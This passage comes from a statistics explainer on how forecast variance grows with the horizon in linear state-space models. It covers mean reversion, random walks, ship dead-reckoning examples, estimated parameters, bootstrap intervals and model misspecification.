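5. The noise is independent from one period to the next and independent of the present state.
6. Premises 2 to 5 hold in every period up to the horizon.

By premises 2, 3 and 6, the state k periods ahead is a known linear combination of the present state and k disturbances, plus a known constant. By premises 1, 4 and 5, the present state and the disturbances are independent Gaussians with known means and variances. The future state is therefore Gaussian, with exactly the mean mₖ and variance Pₖ that the forecaster calculates, and it lies within 1.96√Pₖ of mₖ with 95% probability. This probability is the same for every k because the width of the interval changes with Pₖ.

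The reasoning is valid, so if actual coverage differs from 95% by more than chance would explain, at least one premise is false. All six premises rarely hold together, because forecasters usually have to estimate the coefficients and the true rule may not be linear.

### What remains without the Gaussian premise

Like the one-step formulas, the formulas for mₖ, Pₖ, the covariances between horizons and the variance of a total are exact for belief and noise distributions of any shape, as long as the stated means and variances are right and the other premises hold. They do not require full independence. QuantEcon gives a weaker condition, that each disturbance has mean zero given everything that came before it. This is enough for the mean formula. It also makes the disturbances uncorrelated with one another and with the present state, so the variance and covariance formulas also hold if each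 disturbance still has variance Q given what the forecaster knows now.

If the errors are not Gaussian, the 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed, and neither are the probabilities for whole paths. Chebyshev's inequality still applies at every horizon, but the interval must extend 4.47 standard deviations on each side of the mean to guarantee 95% coverage. In the running example, the ten-step interval becomes 100 ± 58, more than twice as wide as the Gaussian one. Gardner similarly used the error variance at each horizon to set intervals without assuming a distribution for the errors.

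A longer record of past data does not make the forecast errors more Gaussian. Wolf and Wunderli point out that the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent quantities become nearly Gaussian, applies to estimates but not to the future disturbance in a forecast error. A longer horizon can help, because the error is then a sum of many disturbances. With A = 1 they all count equally, and even disturbances that are always +4 or −4 give a nearly Gaussian total after ten periods. With A = 0.5 the latest disturbance contributes about three quarters of the variance at long horizons, so the forecast distribution keeps much of that disturbance's shape.

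## How fast the spread grows

When the forecaster knows the coefficients, the k-step formula gives the forecast variance at every horizon. For a single quantity it becomes

Pₖ = A²ᵏP + Q(1 + A² + A⁴ + … + A²ᵏ⁻²).

The bracket has k terms. If A is 1 or −1, every term is 1 and the bracket equals k. Otherwise, the terms form a geometric series that adds up to (1 − A²ᵏ)/(1 − A²). The growth of the spread therefore depends mainly on whether the absolute value of A is less than, equal to or greater than 1.

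### Random walk, mean reversion and explosive change

In a random walk, A = 1 and

Pₖ = P + kQ.

At long horizons the standard deviation is close to √(kQ), so quadrupling the horizon roughly doubles the spread. In the running example, the standard deviation rises from 13.0 after ten periods to 25.5 after forty.

If A lies between −1 and 1, each period removes part of any deviation from the normal level, which is d/(1 − A). The variance then approaches the stationary variance S = Q/(1 − A²), and the formula can be rewritten as

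Pₖ = S + A²ᵏ(P − S).

With A = 0.8, S = 16/0.36 = 44.4. The gap between the forecast variance and S shrinks by 36% each period, so the variance is 21.8 after one period, 40.6 after five and 44.0 after ten. The variance levels off because old disturbances fade as fast as new ones arrive. A coefficient of −0.8 gives the same variances because only A² enters the formula, but the deviations then alternate in sign.

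If A is above 1, each period magnifies the errors that already exist. With B = Q/(A² − 1), the variance is

Pₖ = A²ᵏ(P + B) − B,

which is exponential growth. The standard deviation eventually grows by the factor A each period, or 10% if A is 1.1. Such a rule can describe a real quantity only for a while, as in the early spread of an infection.

The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast in the running example. The constant d is 20, 0 and −10 in the three cases, which keeps the mean at 100.

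| Periods ahead | A = 0.8 | A = 1 | A = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 61.5 |

The three rules give almost the same spread one period ahead, so good intervals at that horizon are weak evidence that intervals at longer horizons are right. Even coefficients that are much closer together can give different forecasts at long horizons. With A = 0.99, the standard deviation is 12.4 after ten periods, compared with 13.0 for the random walk (A = 1). After a hundred periods it is 26.4, compared with 40.1, because the variance with A = 0.99 is approaching a limit of 804.

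The coefficient A also affects how much a better measurement of the present state would improve the forecast. At ten periods, uncertainty about the present state makes up 0.2% of the forecast variance if A is 0.8, 5% if A is 1 and 12% if A is 1.1. In the explosive case, where A is 1.1, this share never falls below about 10.6%, because the initial error keeps growing along with the errors added in later periods.

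### A level with a changing slope

Some quantities have a direction of movement that itself changes. A ship has a speed, and a company's sales have a growth rate. Let L be the level and s the slope, with

L′ = L + s, s′ = s + u,

where u is slope noise of variance q. A disturbance to the slope in period 1 has no effect on the level until period 2, but then it moves the level by the same amount in every period. By period k it has done so k − 1 times. The disturbance in period 2 has moved the level k − 2 times, and so on. Since the disturbances are independent, together they add

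q[(k − 1)² + (k − 2)² + … + 1²] = q(k − 1)k(2k − 1)/6

to the variance of the level. At long horizons this is close to qk³/3, so doubling the horizon multiplies the standard deviation by about 2.8.

The exact expression depends on when the slope changes within each period. For the vehicle on the straight road, whose acceleration was constant during each second, the sum is q(k³/3 − k/12). For an acceleration that fluctuates continuously, it is qk³/3. At ten periods, the three versions give 285q, 332.5q and 333.3q.

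Business forecasters often use linear exponential smoothing, which revises an estimated level and slope after each observation. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives its k-step error variance as the one-step variance multiplied by

1 + Σ (α + jαγ)², with the sum over j = 1, …, k − 1.

α controls how strongly the latest error changes the level, and γ controls how strongly it changes the slope. The j² inside the sum again makes the variance grow in proportion to k³. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the ten-step variance is 10.6 times the one-step variance. If the slope never changes (γ = 0), it is only 3.25 times as large.

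### A ship out of contact

Suppose a ship reports its exact position and then falls silent. How far it may be from its expected position depends on what the forecaster does not know. Its speed may be known and constant while waves shift its position by an independent random amount each hour, with a standard deviation of 1 km. The variance of the position then grows in proportion to k. Or the speed may be constant but unknown, with a standard deviation of 1 km per hour. An error of 1 km per hour becomes an error of k km after k hours, so the variance grows as k². Finally, the speed may be known at the last report but change at the end of every hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 km per hour. The variance then grows roughly as k³. The standard deviations, in kilometres, are:

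| Hours of silence | Random shifts in position | Unknown constant speed | Randomly changing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 4.9 | 24 | 65.8 |
| 72 | 8.5 | 72 | 349 |

Random shifts partly cancel, whereas an error in a constant speed adds to the forecast error in the same direction every hour. A changing speed has the smallest effect on the spread at first and the largest by the end of the first day.

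Navigators before radio faced this problem when they used dead reckoning between observations of the sun or stars, calculating their position from estimated speed and heading. Dai, Chan and colleagues (2019) analysed 943 ship tracks from 1885 in *Late 19th-Century Navigational Uncertainties and Their Influence on Sea Surface Temperature Estimates*, and estimated the typical error over two hours at 19.2% of the speed and 13.2° of heading. At the ships' median speed of 10.4 km per hour, that is about 4 km along the course and 5 km across it. If the errors are independent from one two-hour period to the next, they grow to about 14 km and 17 km after a day, and to three times as much after nine days. A constant heading error is worse because it does not cancel. At the same speed, a constant error of 8° puts the ship 35 km to one side after a day. Their statistical model includes a separate constant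 heading error for each stretch between observations of the sun or stars.

Dai and colleagues also considered 576 smoother tracks that did not show when the navigators had corrected their positions. The random uncertainty in longitude averaged 18 km with a fix every midnight and 56 km with no fixes. Unlike forecasts, these reconstructions of completed voyages use the known point of arrival, so the uncertainty shrinks again as the ship nears it. For a random walk, knowing the end point halves the variance at the middle of the journey.

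Modern tracking systems usually treat velocity as a random walk, which leads to the k³ growth in the table. This assumption does little harm when radar readings arrive seconds apart, but some ships are out of contact for hours. Millefiori, Braca and Horn (2019), in *Pattern of life model parameterization for exploitation in Command and Control systems*, let the velocity revert to a cruising value using the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a continuous-time version of mean reversion. With reversion rate γ and noise strength σ, the position variance after time t is close to σ²t³/3 at first and to σ²t/γ² later. Speed errors no longer accumulate, so in the long run the position behaves like a random walk around the planned course.

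Mean reversion can greatly reduce the spread. For one ship off Nova Scotia, the fitted reversion rate for east–west velocity was 0.0014 per second, so most of a deviation in speed disappears within about a quarter of an hour. After 72 hours, the fitted parameters give a standard deviation of about 11 km in east–west position, compared with about 2,400 km for the same noise without mean reversion. The true positions were close to the predicted ones, but Millefiori and colleagues had estimated the parameters from the same selected tracks that they then predicted.

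In another example, a satellite took a radar image of the sea off Madagascar about nine hours after a ship's last report. The conventional model's predicted region for the ship was larger than the whole image. The mean-reverting model's region contained only one detected ship, so it was clear which ship had sent the report.

Overestimating the spread also makes suspicious behaviour harder to detect. In *Detecting Anomalous Deviations from Standard Maritime Routes Using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, d'Afflisio, Braca and colleagues examine ships that switch off their transponders, leave their route and later return to it. One cargo ship drifted in the Pacific and met four tuna-fishing boats, possibly to transfer cargo. If the forecast region is too large, it can include the position where such a ship reappears, and the deviation goes unnoticed.

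### Eigenvalues and the stationary covariance

When the state has several parts, the eigenvalues of A play the role of the single coefficient. An eigenvector is a combination of the state's quantities that A simply multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. An error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λᵏ after k periods, so it shrinks if |λ| is less than 1, stays the same size if |λ| is 1, and grows if |λ| is greater than 1. This also holds for the complex eigenvalues of systems that oscillate.

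If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute size, Aᵏ shrinks to zero and the forecast covariance settles at the matrix that solves

P = APAᵀ + Q.

This is the discrete Lyapunov equation. At its solution, the noise adds as much uncertainty each period as the rule removes. For a single quantity, the equation reduces to P = A²P + Q, whose solution is P = Q/(1 − A²). QuantEcon notes that the covariance converges to the same limit from any starting value.

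An eigenvalue of 1 does not always make the variance grow, because there may be no uncertainty in that part of the state. For example, modellers often include the number 1 in the state so that the matrix can add a constant. This entry gives the matrix an eigenvalue of 1, but the entry's variance is always zero.

The spread can also grow faster than the eigenvalues alone suggest. The matrix for a level and a slope, [1 1; 0 1], has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but its kth power is [1 k; 0 1], so an error in the slope adds variance to the level in proportion to k². If the slope is known exactly and has no noise, only the noise in the level accumulates, and the variance grows linearly. The online textbook chapter *State Space Models* uses this structure for global temperature, with a level that follows a random walk and a constant drift.

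Suppose a seasonal model sets each quarter's value equal to the value four quarters earlier plus new noise of variance Q. Given the last four values, the forecast variance is Q for each of the next four quarters, 2Q for each of the four after that, and so on. It rises only once a year because each quarter's noise carries over only to the same quarter in later years.

### Temporary growth in a stable system

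Stability concerns the long run, and the spread in a stable system can first grow a great deal. Imagine a tank that loses 10% of its contents each day and receives an inflow. The inflow is also returning to normal, losing 10% of its deviation each day. With both quantities measured as deviations from normal, and the tank first,

A = [0.9 1; 0 0.9].

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. Suppose the forecaster knows the contents of the tank exactly but is unsure of the inflow, with variance 1, and that there is no process noise. The kth power of A has k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ in its upper right corner, so the variance of the contents is

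k² × 0.81ᵏ⁻¹.

This is 1 after one day, 10.8 after five and 15.0 after nine or ten. It then falls to 7.3 after twenty days and below 0.1 after fifty. An unusually high inflow keeps adding to the tank before it fades, and for the first nine days it adds more uncertainty than drainage removes.

The same mechanism magnifies process noise. Let the inflow receive noise of variance 1 each day and the tank none. If a is the stationary variance of the contents, c that of the inflow and b their covariance, the matrix equation becomes

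c = 0.81c + 1, b = 0.81b + 0.9c, a = 0.81a + 1.8b + c.

Solving these in order gives c = 5.3, b = 24.9 and a = 263.9. The stationary variance of the contents is about fifty times that of the inflow, although both return to normal at the same rate.

The spread of a forecast can also rise above its stationary value and then fall back. If the variance of the inflow is initially 100 and the noise continues, the variance of the contents rises from zero to about 1,590 after ten days, then declines towards 264. Checking only that the eigenvalues are below 1 would not reveal this peak.

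### When the spread shrinks

In the mean-reverting case, the forecaster can be more certain about the distant future than about the present. With A = 0.8 and a present variance of 100 instead of 9, the forecast variance is 80 after one period, 67.2 after two and 45.1 after ten, and it continues to fall towards 44.4.

The spread shrinks with the horizon whenever P is larger than the stationary variance, Q/(1 − A²). For example, the temperature of a cold store may be very uncertain after a power cut, but once the power is back, the cooling system will bring it close to its usual level. Shrinking normally requires an unusual event of this kind. If a process has run undisturbed for a long time, a forecaster who knows the rule can assign it the stationary variance without taking any measurements, and measurements can only reduce that variance. The spread then grows with the horizon, as in the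 running example.

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, describe it as well known that the errors of optimal forecasts increase with the horizon. This is consistent with the counterexample because the two involve different comparisons. The result compares forecasts of the same event made at different dates, such as forecasts of this year's economic growth made last autumn and this summer. The later forecast can use everything the earlier one used, so its expected squared error cannot be larger. The counterexample compares forecasts made on the same date for different periods, and a later period can be easier to predict.

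Even for a single event, the spread need not grow steadily. In a model that Krüger and Plett matched roughly to German data, the typical error is almost constant during the last ten weeks of the year being forecast. It rises steeply as the horizon lengthens from about 20 to 70 weeks and is nearly flat again beyond 80. This happens because annual growth compares the average output of two years, which makes it approximately a weighted sum of 103 weekly growth rates, with the largest weight at the turn of the year and very small weights at both ends. The weekly rates still unknown in the final weeks therefore have little weight, while at horizons beyond 80 weeks almost all the weight is already on unknown rates.

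### A fixed trend or a random walk with drift

A series that rises irregularly can come from two very different rules. One is a fixed straight line plus an independent error in each period,

yₜ = a + bt + uₜ,

and the other is a random walk with drift,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + wₜ.

Suppose u and w both have a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster knows the coefficients and the latest value. For the fixed trend, the forecast standard deviation is 4 at every horizon, because the only unknown is the error in the period being forecast. For the random walk, it is 12.6 after ten periods and 40 after a hundred.

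The rules also treat the latest observation differently. If it is 10 units above the line, the next value will on average be back on the line under the fixed trend, but still 10 units above it under the random walk. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives this as a reason to prefer the random walk for technology costs, since shocks accumulate and errors grow with the horizon even when the parameters are perfectly known. Most of the cost records were too short for standard statistical tests to tell the two rules apart.

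Both rules may fit the same past data. The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* applies them to annual numbers of visitors to Australia. Both give estimated growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, so their central forecasts differ little, but the prediction intervals are much wider for the random walk.

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, calculated how choosing the wrong model affects forecasts. Suppose first that the fixed trend is true and its errors have variance σ². A forecaster who uses the random walk starts from the latest value and so carries its error forward. The expected squared error is 2σ², twice what the true model would give, but it does not grow with the horizon. The variance the forecaster reports does grow, because the random walk adds the variance of the one-period changes, 2σ², at each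 step. At ten periods the reported variance is 20σ², so the interval is about 3.2 times as wide as it should be for that forecast.

The opposite mistake can increase the forecast error far more. Suppose the series is a random walk with noise variance σ², but the forecaster uses a line that starts at the first value and has the correct slope. After 100 periods, the series' deviation from the line has variance 100σ². The expected squared error for the next period is therefore 101σ², compared with σ² for the correct rule. At a horizon of 100 periods it is 200σ², compared with 100σ².

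The intervals around the line are also too narrow. Over the record, the average squared distance from the line is about 50σ². A forecaster who treats this as a constant error variance will get 95% intervals that contain the next value about 83% of the time and the value 100 periods ahead about 68% of the time. These results assume a known slope, and estimating it adds further error under either rule.

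### Forecasts in logarithms

Prices, populations and costs cannot be negative and tend to change by percentages, so forecasters often apply the linear model to the logarithm. A random walk with drift in the logarithm describes a quantity that grows or shrinks at a steady average rate, with random percentage disturbances. The formulas for the mean and variance apply to the logarithm, and the forecaster then converts the result back.

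If the logarithm of a quantity has forecast mean m and variance V, the 95% interval for the quantity runs from e^(m − 1.96√V) to e^(m + 1.96√V). These endpoints are the central value e^m divided and multiplied by e^(1.96√V).

Suppose a technology costs 100 now, and the logarithm of its cost falls by an average of 0.1 a year. That is almost 10% a year, roughly the rate that Farmer and Lafond report for solar modules since 1980. If the yearly disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.15, the logarithm has a variance of 10 × 0.0225 = 0.225 after ten years. The central value is then 36.8. Dividing and multiplying it by 2.53 gives a 95% interval from 14.5 to 93.2. The upper end is 56 units above the central value and the lower end is 22 below it.

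The central value is the median, meaning that the cost is equally likely to be above or below it. It is no longer the mean. If a cost is equally likely to halve from 100 to 50 or to double to 200, the average of the logarithms corresponds to 100, but the average cost is 125. For a Gaussian logarithm,

median = e^m, mean = e^(m + V/2).

In the example the mean is 41.2, about 12% above the median. For a random walk this gap widens with the horizon because V grows. If the yearly disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.5, V/2 would increase by 0.125 a year while m fell by 0.1. The median cost would fall by almost 10% a year, but the mean would rise by 2.5% a year because of a small chance of very high costs.

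Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, partly because it does not require an estimate of the variance. A company can also use the median to judge whether its costs are more likely to be above or below some level. The mean is appropriate for a budget that must be right on average over many such purchases, but it depends on the variance, so any mistake in the variance changes the central forecast as well as the interval.

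## Coefficients that have to be estimated

The argument for 95% coverage at every horizon assumed that the forecaster knows the coefficients A and d and the noise variance Q. In practice the forecaster usually has to estimate all three from past data, and a plug-in forecast treats the estimates as exact. Ericsson and Marquez (1989) point out in *Exact and Approximate Multi-Period Mean-Square Forecast Errors For Dynamic Econometric Models* that future disturbances and estimated coefficients both add to a forecast's uncertainty, but practical intervals usually allow only for the disturbances.

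More data reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the record lengthens, if the coefficients stay constant. Uncertainty about the present state levels off above zero, because the state keeps changing and old readings become less relevant. In the running example with A = 1 and one reading per period, the variance of the filter's estimate settles at about 13.2. Past data cannot reduce future noise or remove the errors of a wrong model.

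### A random walk with an estimated drift

In a random walk with drift b, each change is b plus an independent disturbance with variance K², in the notation of Farmer and Lafond (this K is not the filter's gain). Suppose the forecaster knows the latest value exactly and estimates b by averaging the last n changes. The estimate b̂ equals b plus the average of n disturbances, so its variance is K²/n.

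The forecast k periods ahead is the latest value plus kb̂. The outcome is the latest value plus kb plus k new disturbances. The forecast error is therefore

k(b − b̂) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ.

The error in b̂ comes from past disturbances and the rest from future ones, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

forecast variance = k²K²/n + kK² = K²(k + k²/n).

As with the ship out of contact, random shifts produce the term in k, and an error in a constant speed produces the term in k². The two terms are equal when k = n, so when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, the variance is twice what it would be with a known drift. The table gives the factor that multiplies K².

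| Periods ahead | Drift known | n = 100 | n = 20 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 100 |

With five past changes and a horizon of 20, the factor is 100 instead of 20. If K² is 16, as in the running example, the standard deviation is 40 instead of 17.9. A plug-in interval that leaves out the error in the drift would contain the outcome about 62% of the time instead of 95%. One period ahead, the same omission reduces coverage only to about 93%.

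Farmer and Lafond, who tested the formula on 53 technologies, credit its more general form to a 1991 paper by Sampson. Sampson also showed that the squared term appears when the forecaster fits a straight line to the data instead.

The k-step formula gives the same answer if the drift becomes a second part of the state, with no noise of its own. With the level first,

A = [1 1; 0 1], P = [0 0; 0 K²/n], Q = [K² 0; 0 0].

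The matrix A is the same as for a level and a slope, so the initial uncertainty about the drift adds k²K²/n to the variance of the level. The noise enters only the level and adds K² to its variance each period. A filter also gives the drift a variance of K²/n if it starts with no information about the drift and treats each past change as a noisy measurement of it.

The state form also makes it easy to use outside knowledge. Suppose experience with similar series had already given the forecaster an independent estimate of the drift with variance K²/5. Five observed changes would then reduce the variance to K²/10, and the factor at 20 periods would be 60 instead of 100.

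### When the noise variance is estimated too

The formula still contains K², which the forecaster has to estimate from the same n changes. The usual estimate K̂² is the sum of the squared deviations of these changes from b̂, divided by n − 1. For Gaussian changes, (n − 1)K̂²/K² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared independent standard Gaussians. K̂² is also independent of b̂ and of the future disturbances.

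A standard Gaussian divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared quantity over its degrees of freedom has, by definition, a Student t distribution. The ratio

forecast error / (K̂ √(k + k²/n))

has exactly this form, so it follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom at every horizon. This distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian because K̂ is sometimes much too small, which makes an ordinary error look enormous. Its variance is the degrees of freedom divided by the same number less 2, so for n above 3

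E[(forecast error/K̂)²] = ((n − 1)/(n − 3)) (k + k²/n).

With n = 5 the extra factor is 2, and the mean squared normalised error at 20 periods is 200. With n = 3 the factor is infinite, although the forecaster can still calculate an interval from the percentiles of the t distribution. With n = 33 the factor is 1.07.

For a 95% interval with n = 5, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78. At 20 periods, the correct interval extends 27.8K̂ on each side of the forecast, while the plug-in interval extends 8.8K̂ and contains the outcome about 57% of the time.

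In the earlier solar example, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.1 a year, with noise of standard deviation 0.15. Treating both numbers as known gave a ten-year interval from 14.5 to 93.2 for a cost now at 100. But Farmer and Lafond estimated them from 33 yearly changes. Allowing for error in those estimates widens the interval to between 12.2 and 110.8, which includes costs above today's.

When the noise variance is known, the expected cost is e^(m + V/2). V now contains a term in k², so the expected cost must eventually rise, even if the median keeps falling. If the drift were estimated from only five changes, the rise would start after about 20 years. If the forecaster estimates the noise variance as well, the logarithm of the cost has a Student t distribution, which makes the expected cost infinite at every horizon but leaves the median unchanged.

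### An estimated coefficient A

The drift enters the forecast by addition, but A multiplies the state and a k-step forecast multiplies by it k times. Let μ be the present deviation from the long-run mean, which for the moment the forecaster knows. The correct k-step mean is Aᵏμ. If the estimate of A is wrong by a small amount δ, the forecast is

(A + δ)ᵏμ ≈ Aᵏμ + kAᵏ⁻¹μδ.

The factor k appears because the same error enters at each of the k steps, and Aᵏ⁻¹ appears because the other k − 1 steps shrink its effect. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) derives the general version, which uses a matrix of derivatives to propagate the covariance of the one-step coefficients to the k-step forecast. The approximation is good when the estimation errors are small and the k-step forecast is roughly linear in the coefficients.

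If A is between 0.5 and 1, the error that a misestimated A causes in the central forecast first rises with the horizon and then fades. If A is between 0 and 0.5, this error never exceeds its one-step size. With A = 0.8 and 36 observations, the standard error of the estimate of A is about √((1 − A²)/n) = 0.1. If the quantity is now 20 units above its long-run mean, the resulting standard deviation of the central forecast is 2.0 after one period, 4.1 after four or five, 2.7 after ten and 0.6 after twenty. In the running example, this added uncertainty raises the five-step variance from 40.6 to about 57, and the coverage of the plug-in interval falls to about 90%. If the quantity were at its long-run mean, an error in A would not affect the central forecast.

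At long horizons the central forecast no longer depends much on A, but the stated spread does. The true long-run standard deviation is 6.7. A forecaster who estimates A as 0.7 will get 5.6, and one who estimates it as 0.9 will get 9.2. Estimates of A are more often too low than too high. *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) describes the least-squares estimate as biased towards zero, especially when A is close to 1. When the forecaster also has to estimate the mean, the estimate of A is too low by about (1 + 3A)/n on average, according to an approximation by the statistician Maurice Kendall. Here that is 0.09, almost as large as the standard error.

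An error in the estimated long-run mean does not shrink as the horizon grows, because distant forecasts converge to that estimate. In the example, the variance of this error is roughly Q/(n(1 − A)²) = 11.1, which raises the long-run forecast variance from 44.4 to about 55.6.

### Why the forecast is no longer Gaussian

If A and the state are both uncertain and Gaussian, their product is not Gaussian. For example, the product of two independent standard Gaussians has variance 1 but lies more than three standard deviations from zero about 2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian. When the state is known and only A is uncertain, the next state is still Gaussian. The state after that is not, because the second step multiplies the uncertain A by a state that already depends on A.

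The distribution becomes lopsided over several steps. If A is estimated at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation of 20 units leads to a ten-step mean of 2.1. The mean is 0.6 if A is one standard deviation lower and 7.0 if it is one standard deviation higher. The first-order approximation gives a symmetrical range of 2.1 ± 2.7, which wrongly includes negative values.

A worse consequence of a Gaussian belief about A is that the forecast variance grows without bound as the horizon lengthens, even if the mean of the belief is well below 1. For any number c greater than 1, a Gaussian distribution gives some positive probability p to values of A above c. The average of A²ᵏ is then at least p × c²ᵏ, which grows exponentially with k however small p is. In the example, A has only a 2.3% probability of exceeding 1, but the uncertainty about A gives the forecast mean a standard deviation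 of 5.8 after 10 periods, 33 after 25 and more than 50,000 after 50.

These figures reflect values of A that the forecaster considers very unlikely. With A at its 97.5th percentile, the forecast mean after 50 periods is only about 16. Percentiles are therefore a safer basis for long-range intervals than the variance. A forecaster with good reason to think the process is mean-reverting can instead exclude values of A outside −1 to 1, so that the variance grows no faster than that of a random walk.

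### Putting the parameters into the state

If the unknown parameter is a drift, a constant or the effect of a known outside influence, the simplest remedy is to add it to the state, as above. The model stays linear, so the usual formulas give the exact forecast with little extra computation, provided that the belief about the parameter is Gaussian and the noise variances are known. This does not work for A, because A and x would both be parts of the state, and the model is no longer linear when it multiplies them together.

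A linear approximation can extend the method. *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) applies one to Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing with a level, a slope and seasonal factors. Its smoothing coefficients determine how strongly the latest error changes each of these. The approximation uses derivatives to estimate how errors in the coefficients would change the forecasts, and adds the resulting variance to that of the noise. It is quick to compute, but it assumes that the coefficient errors are small and Gaussian, and the paper's version still treats the estimated noise variance as exact.

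### Averaging over the parameters by simulation

A Bayesian forecaster averages the forecasts from all plausible parameter values, weighted by their probability given the data (the posterior probability). There is rarely a formula for this average, but simulation can approximate it. Snyder and colleagues drew a noise variance from its approximate posterior distribution, then drew a set of smoothing coefficients, and simulated future values with them. They repeated this 1,000 times, with 1,000 simulated futures for each draw, and took the intervals from the pooled results. Negative smoothing coefficients are impossible in their model, so they set negative draws to zero.

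They tested the methods on quarterly series simulated from the Holt–Winters model itself. The table gives coverage as a percentage of the stated level, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals and horizons of one to eight quarters.

| Quarters of data | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| 36 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| 72 | 92 | 95 | 95 |

Simulation gave the largest improvement where data were scarcest, but it did not restore full coverage. It treated the estimated starting level, slope and seasonal factors as known and used a Gaussian approximation for the coefficients. It took less than a minute per series on a desktop computer of the time. The method also requires a prior distribution for the parameters, and the prior matters most when the record is short.

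Simulating many futures does not by itself account for parameter uncertainty. Li, Zhou and Pitt (2026), in *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models*, simulated 10,000 paths of American death rates from a linear Gaussian model but held the parameters fixed at their estimates. They compared this model with a two-stage method that first estimated a monthly mortality index and then treated it as observed data when fitting the rule of change. The two-stage method put the noise variance of the index at 1.45, compared with 5.56 from joint estimation, and its intervals were much narrower. They attribute part of the difference to uncertainty that the second stage left out.

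### The bootstrap

The bootstrap needs no prior. The forecaster fits the model and uses it to generate many artificial records, each with its own future. The forecaster then refits the model to each record, forecasts that record's future and computes the errors. These errors include both future noise and estimation error, and their percentiles give the forecast interval. The disturbances in the artificial records can be drawn from the residuals (the fitted model's one-step errors) or from a Gaussian distribution with the estimated variance.

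Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, compared the two versions for a model with a level and a slope. With 20 observations, coverage was 84.5% of the stated level when they resampled the residuals and 90.7% with Gaussian disturbances. With 50 observations, the figures were 96.4% and 98.6%. A thousand refits took 30 to 60 seconds on their computer. *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) gives 200 to 500 refits as typical. The computing time is greatest for models that are slow to fit and for companies that forecast thousands of products.

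A bootstrap can do worse than ignoring the uncertainty in the coefficients. Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995), in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, tested 90% intervals for a version of Holt–Winters in which the seasonal factors multiply the level. With 32 quarters of data, a bootstrap that resampled residuals gave 81% coverage one quarter ahead and 70% eight quarters ahead. Holding the smoothing coefficients fixed gave 85% and 73%, and a bootstrap with Gaussian disturbances gave 91% and 80%. Ord and colleagues credit the last result partly to the test data, which also had Gaussian disturbances. That may not fully explain it, because the Gaussian bootstrap still did better than resampling residuals when Snyder and Grose generated their data from a heavier-tailed distribution.

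Errors in the fitted model carry over to the artificial records. If the estimate of A is too low, every record reverts to its mean too quickly. If the form of the model is wrong, the records have the wrong form too. In simulations of count data, *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) found that a bootstrap based on a wrong model gave slightly narrower intervals than one that did not use the model to generate its records.

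A bootstrap must also preserve the dependence between periods. *tsbootstrap* (2026) tested confidence intervals on mean-reverting series with A = 0.9 and 200 observations. Resampling observations independently gave 27.8% coverage, and resampling blocks of neighbouring observations gave about 70%. Fitting an autoregression, which predicts each value from earlier ones, and generating new series from it gave 83.1%.

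### How much the correction matters

The coverage lost by using plug-in intervals depends mainly on the length of the record relative to the number of parameters and the horizon. *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) measured this loss in a model of insurance claims by calculating the same intervals with estimated and with true parameters. For the smallest tables of past claims, coverage was 81.0% with estimates and 94.7% with the true values. For the largest, it was 93.6% and 95.7%. In simulated clinical trials, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Future Event Counts at Interim Analyses of Time-to-Event Trials* (2026) found that plug-in intervals always had lower coverage than bootstrap intervals. Longer patient follow-up helped, but the coverage of plug-in intervals was still too low at long horizons.

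With a longer record, choosing a model's structure can matter more than estimating its coefficients. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a test on 10,000 artificial series, with 90 observations for fitting and 10 for checking the forecasts. When the software was given the number of past values and past disturbances in the model and had only to estimate the coefficients, coverage was just below the stated 80% and 95%. When it also had to choose the structure from the data, coverage was noticeably lower, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. To include this source of error in a bootstrap, the forecaster has to choose the structure again for every bootstrap record, not only refit the coefficients.

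## When the linear model is wrong

A longer record reduces the error in an estimated coefficient but does not remove misspecification, a lasting difference between the forecaster's model and the process that generates the data. The cases here keep the true process linear and Gaussian and change one feature of the model at a time. Unless a filter is involved, the forecaster correctly believes that the present quantity is about 100, with variance 9.

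### A wrong coefficient

Suppose the forecaster assumes that the quantity returns to 100 with A = 0.8, but it is really a random walk. Both rules give a forecast mean of 100 at every horizon because the quantity starts there. Only the variances differ:

stated variance = 44.4 − 0.64ᵏ × 35.4, true variance = 9 + 16k.

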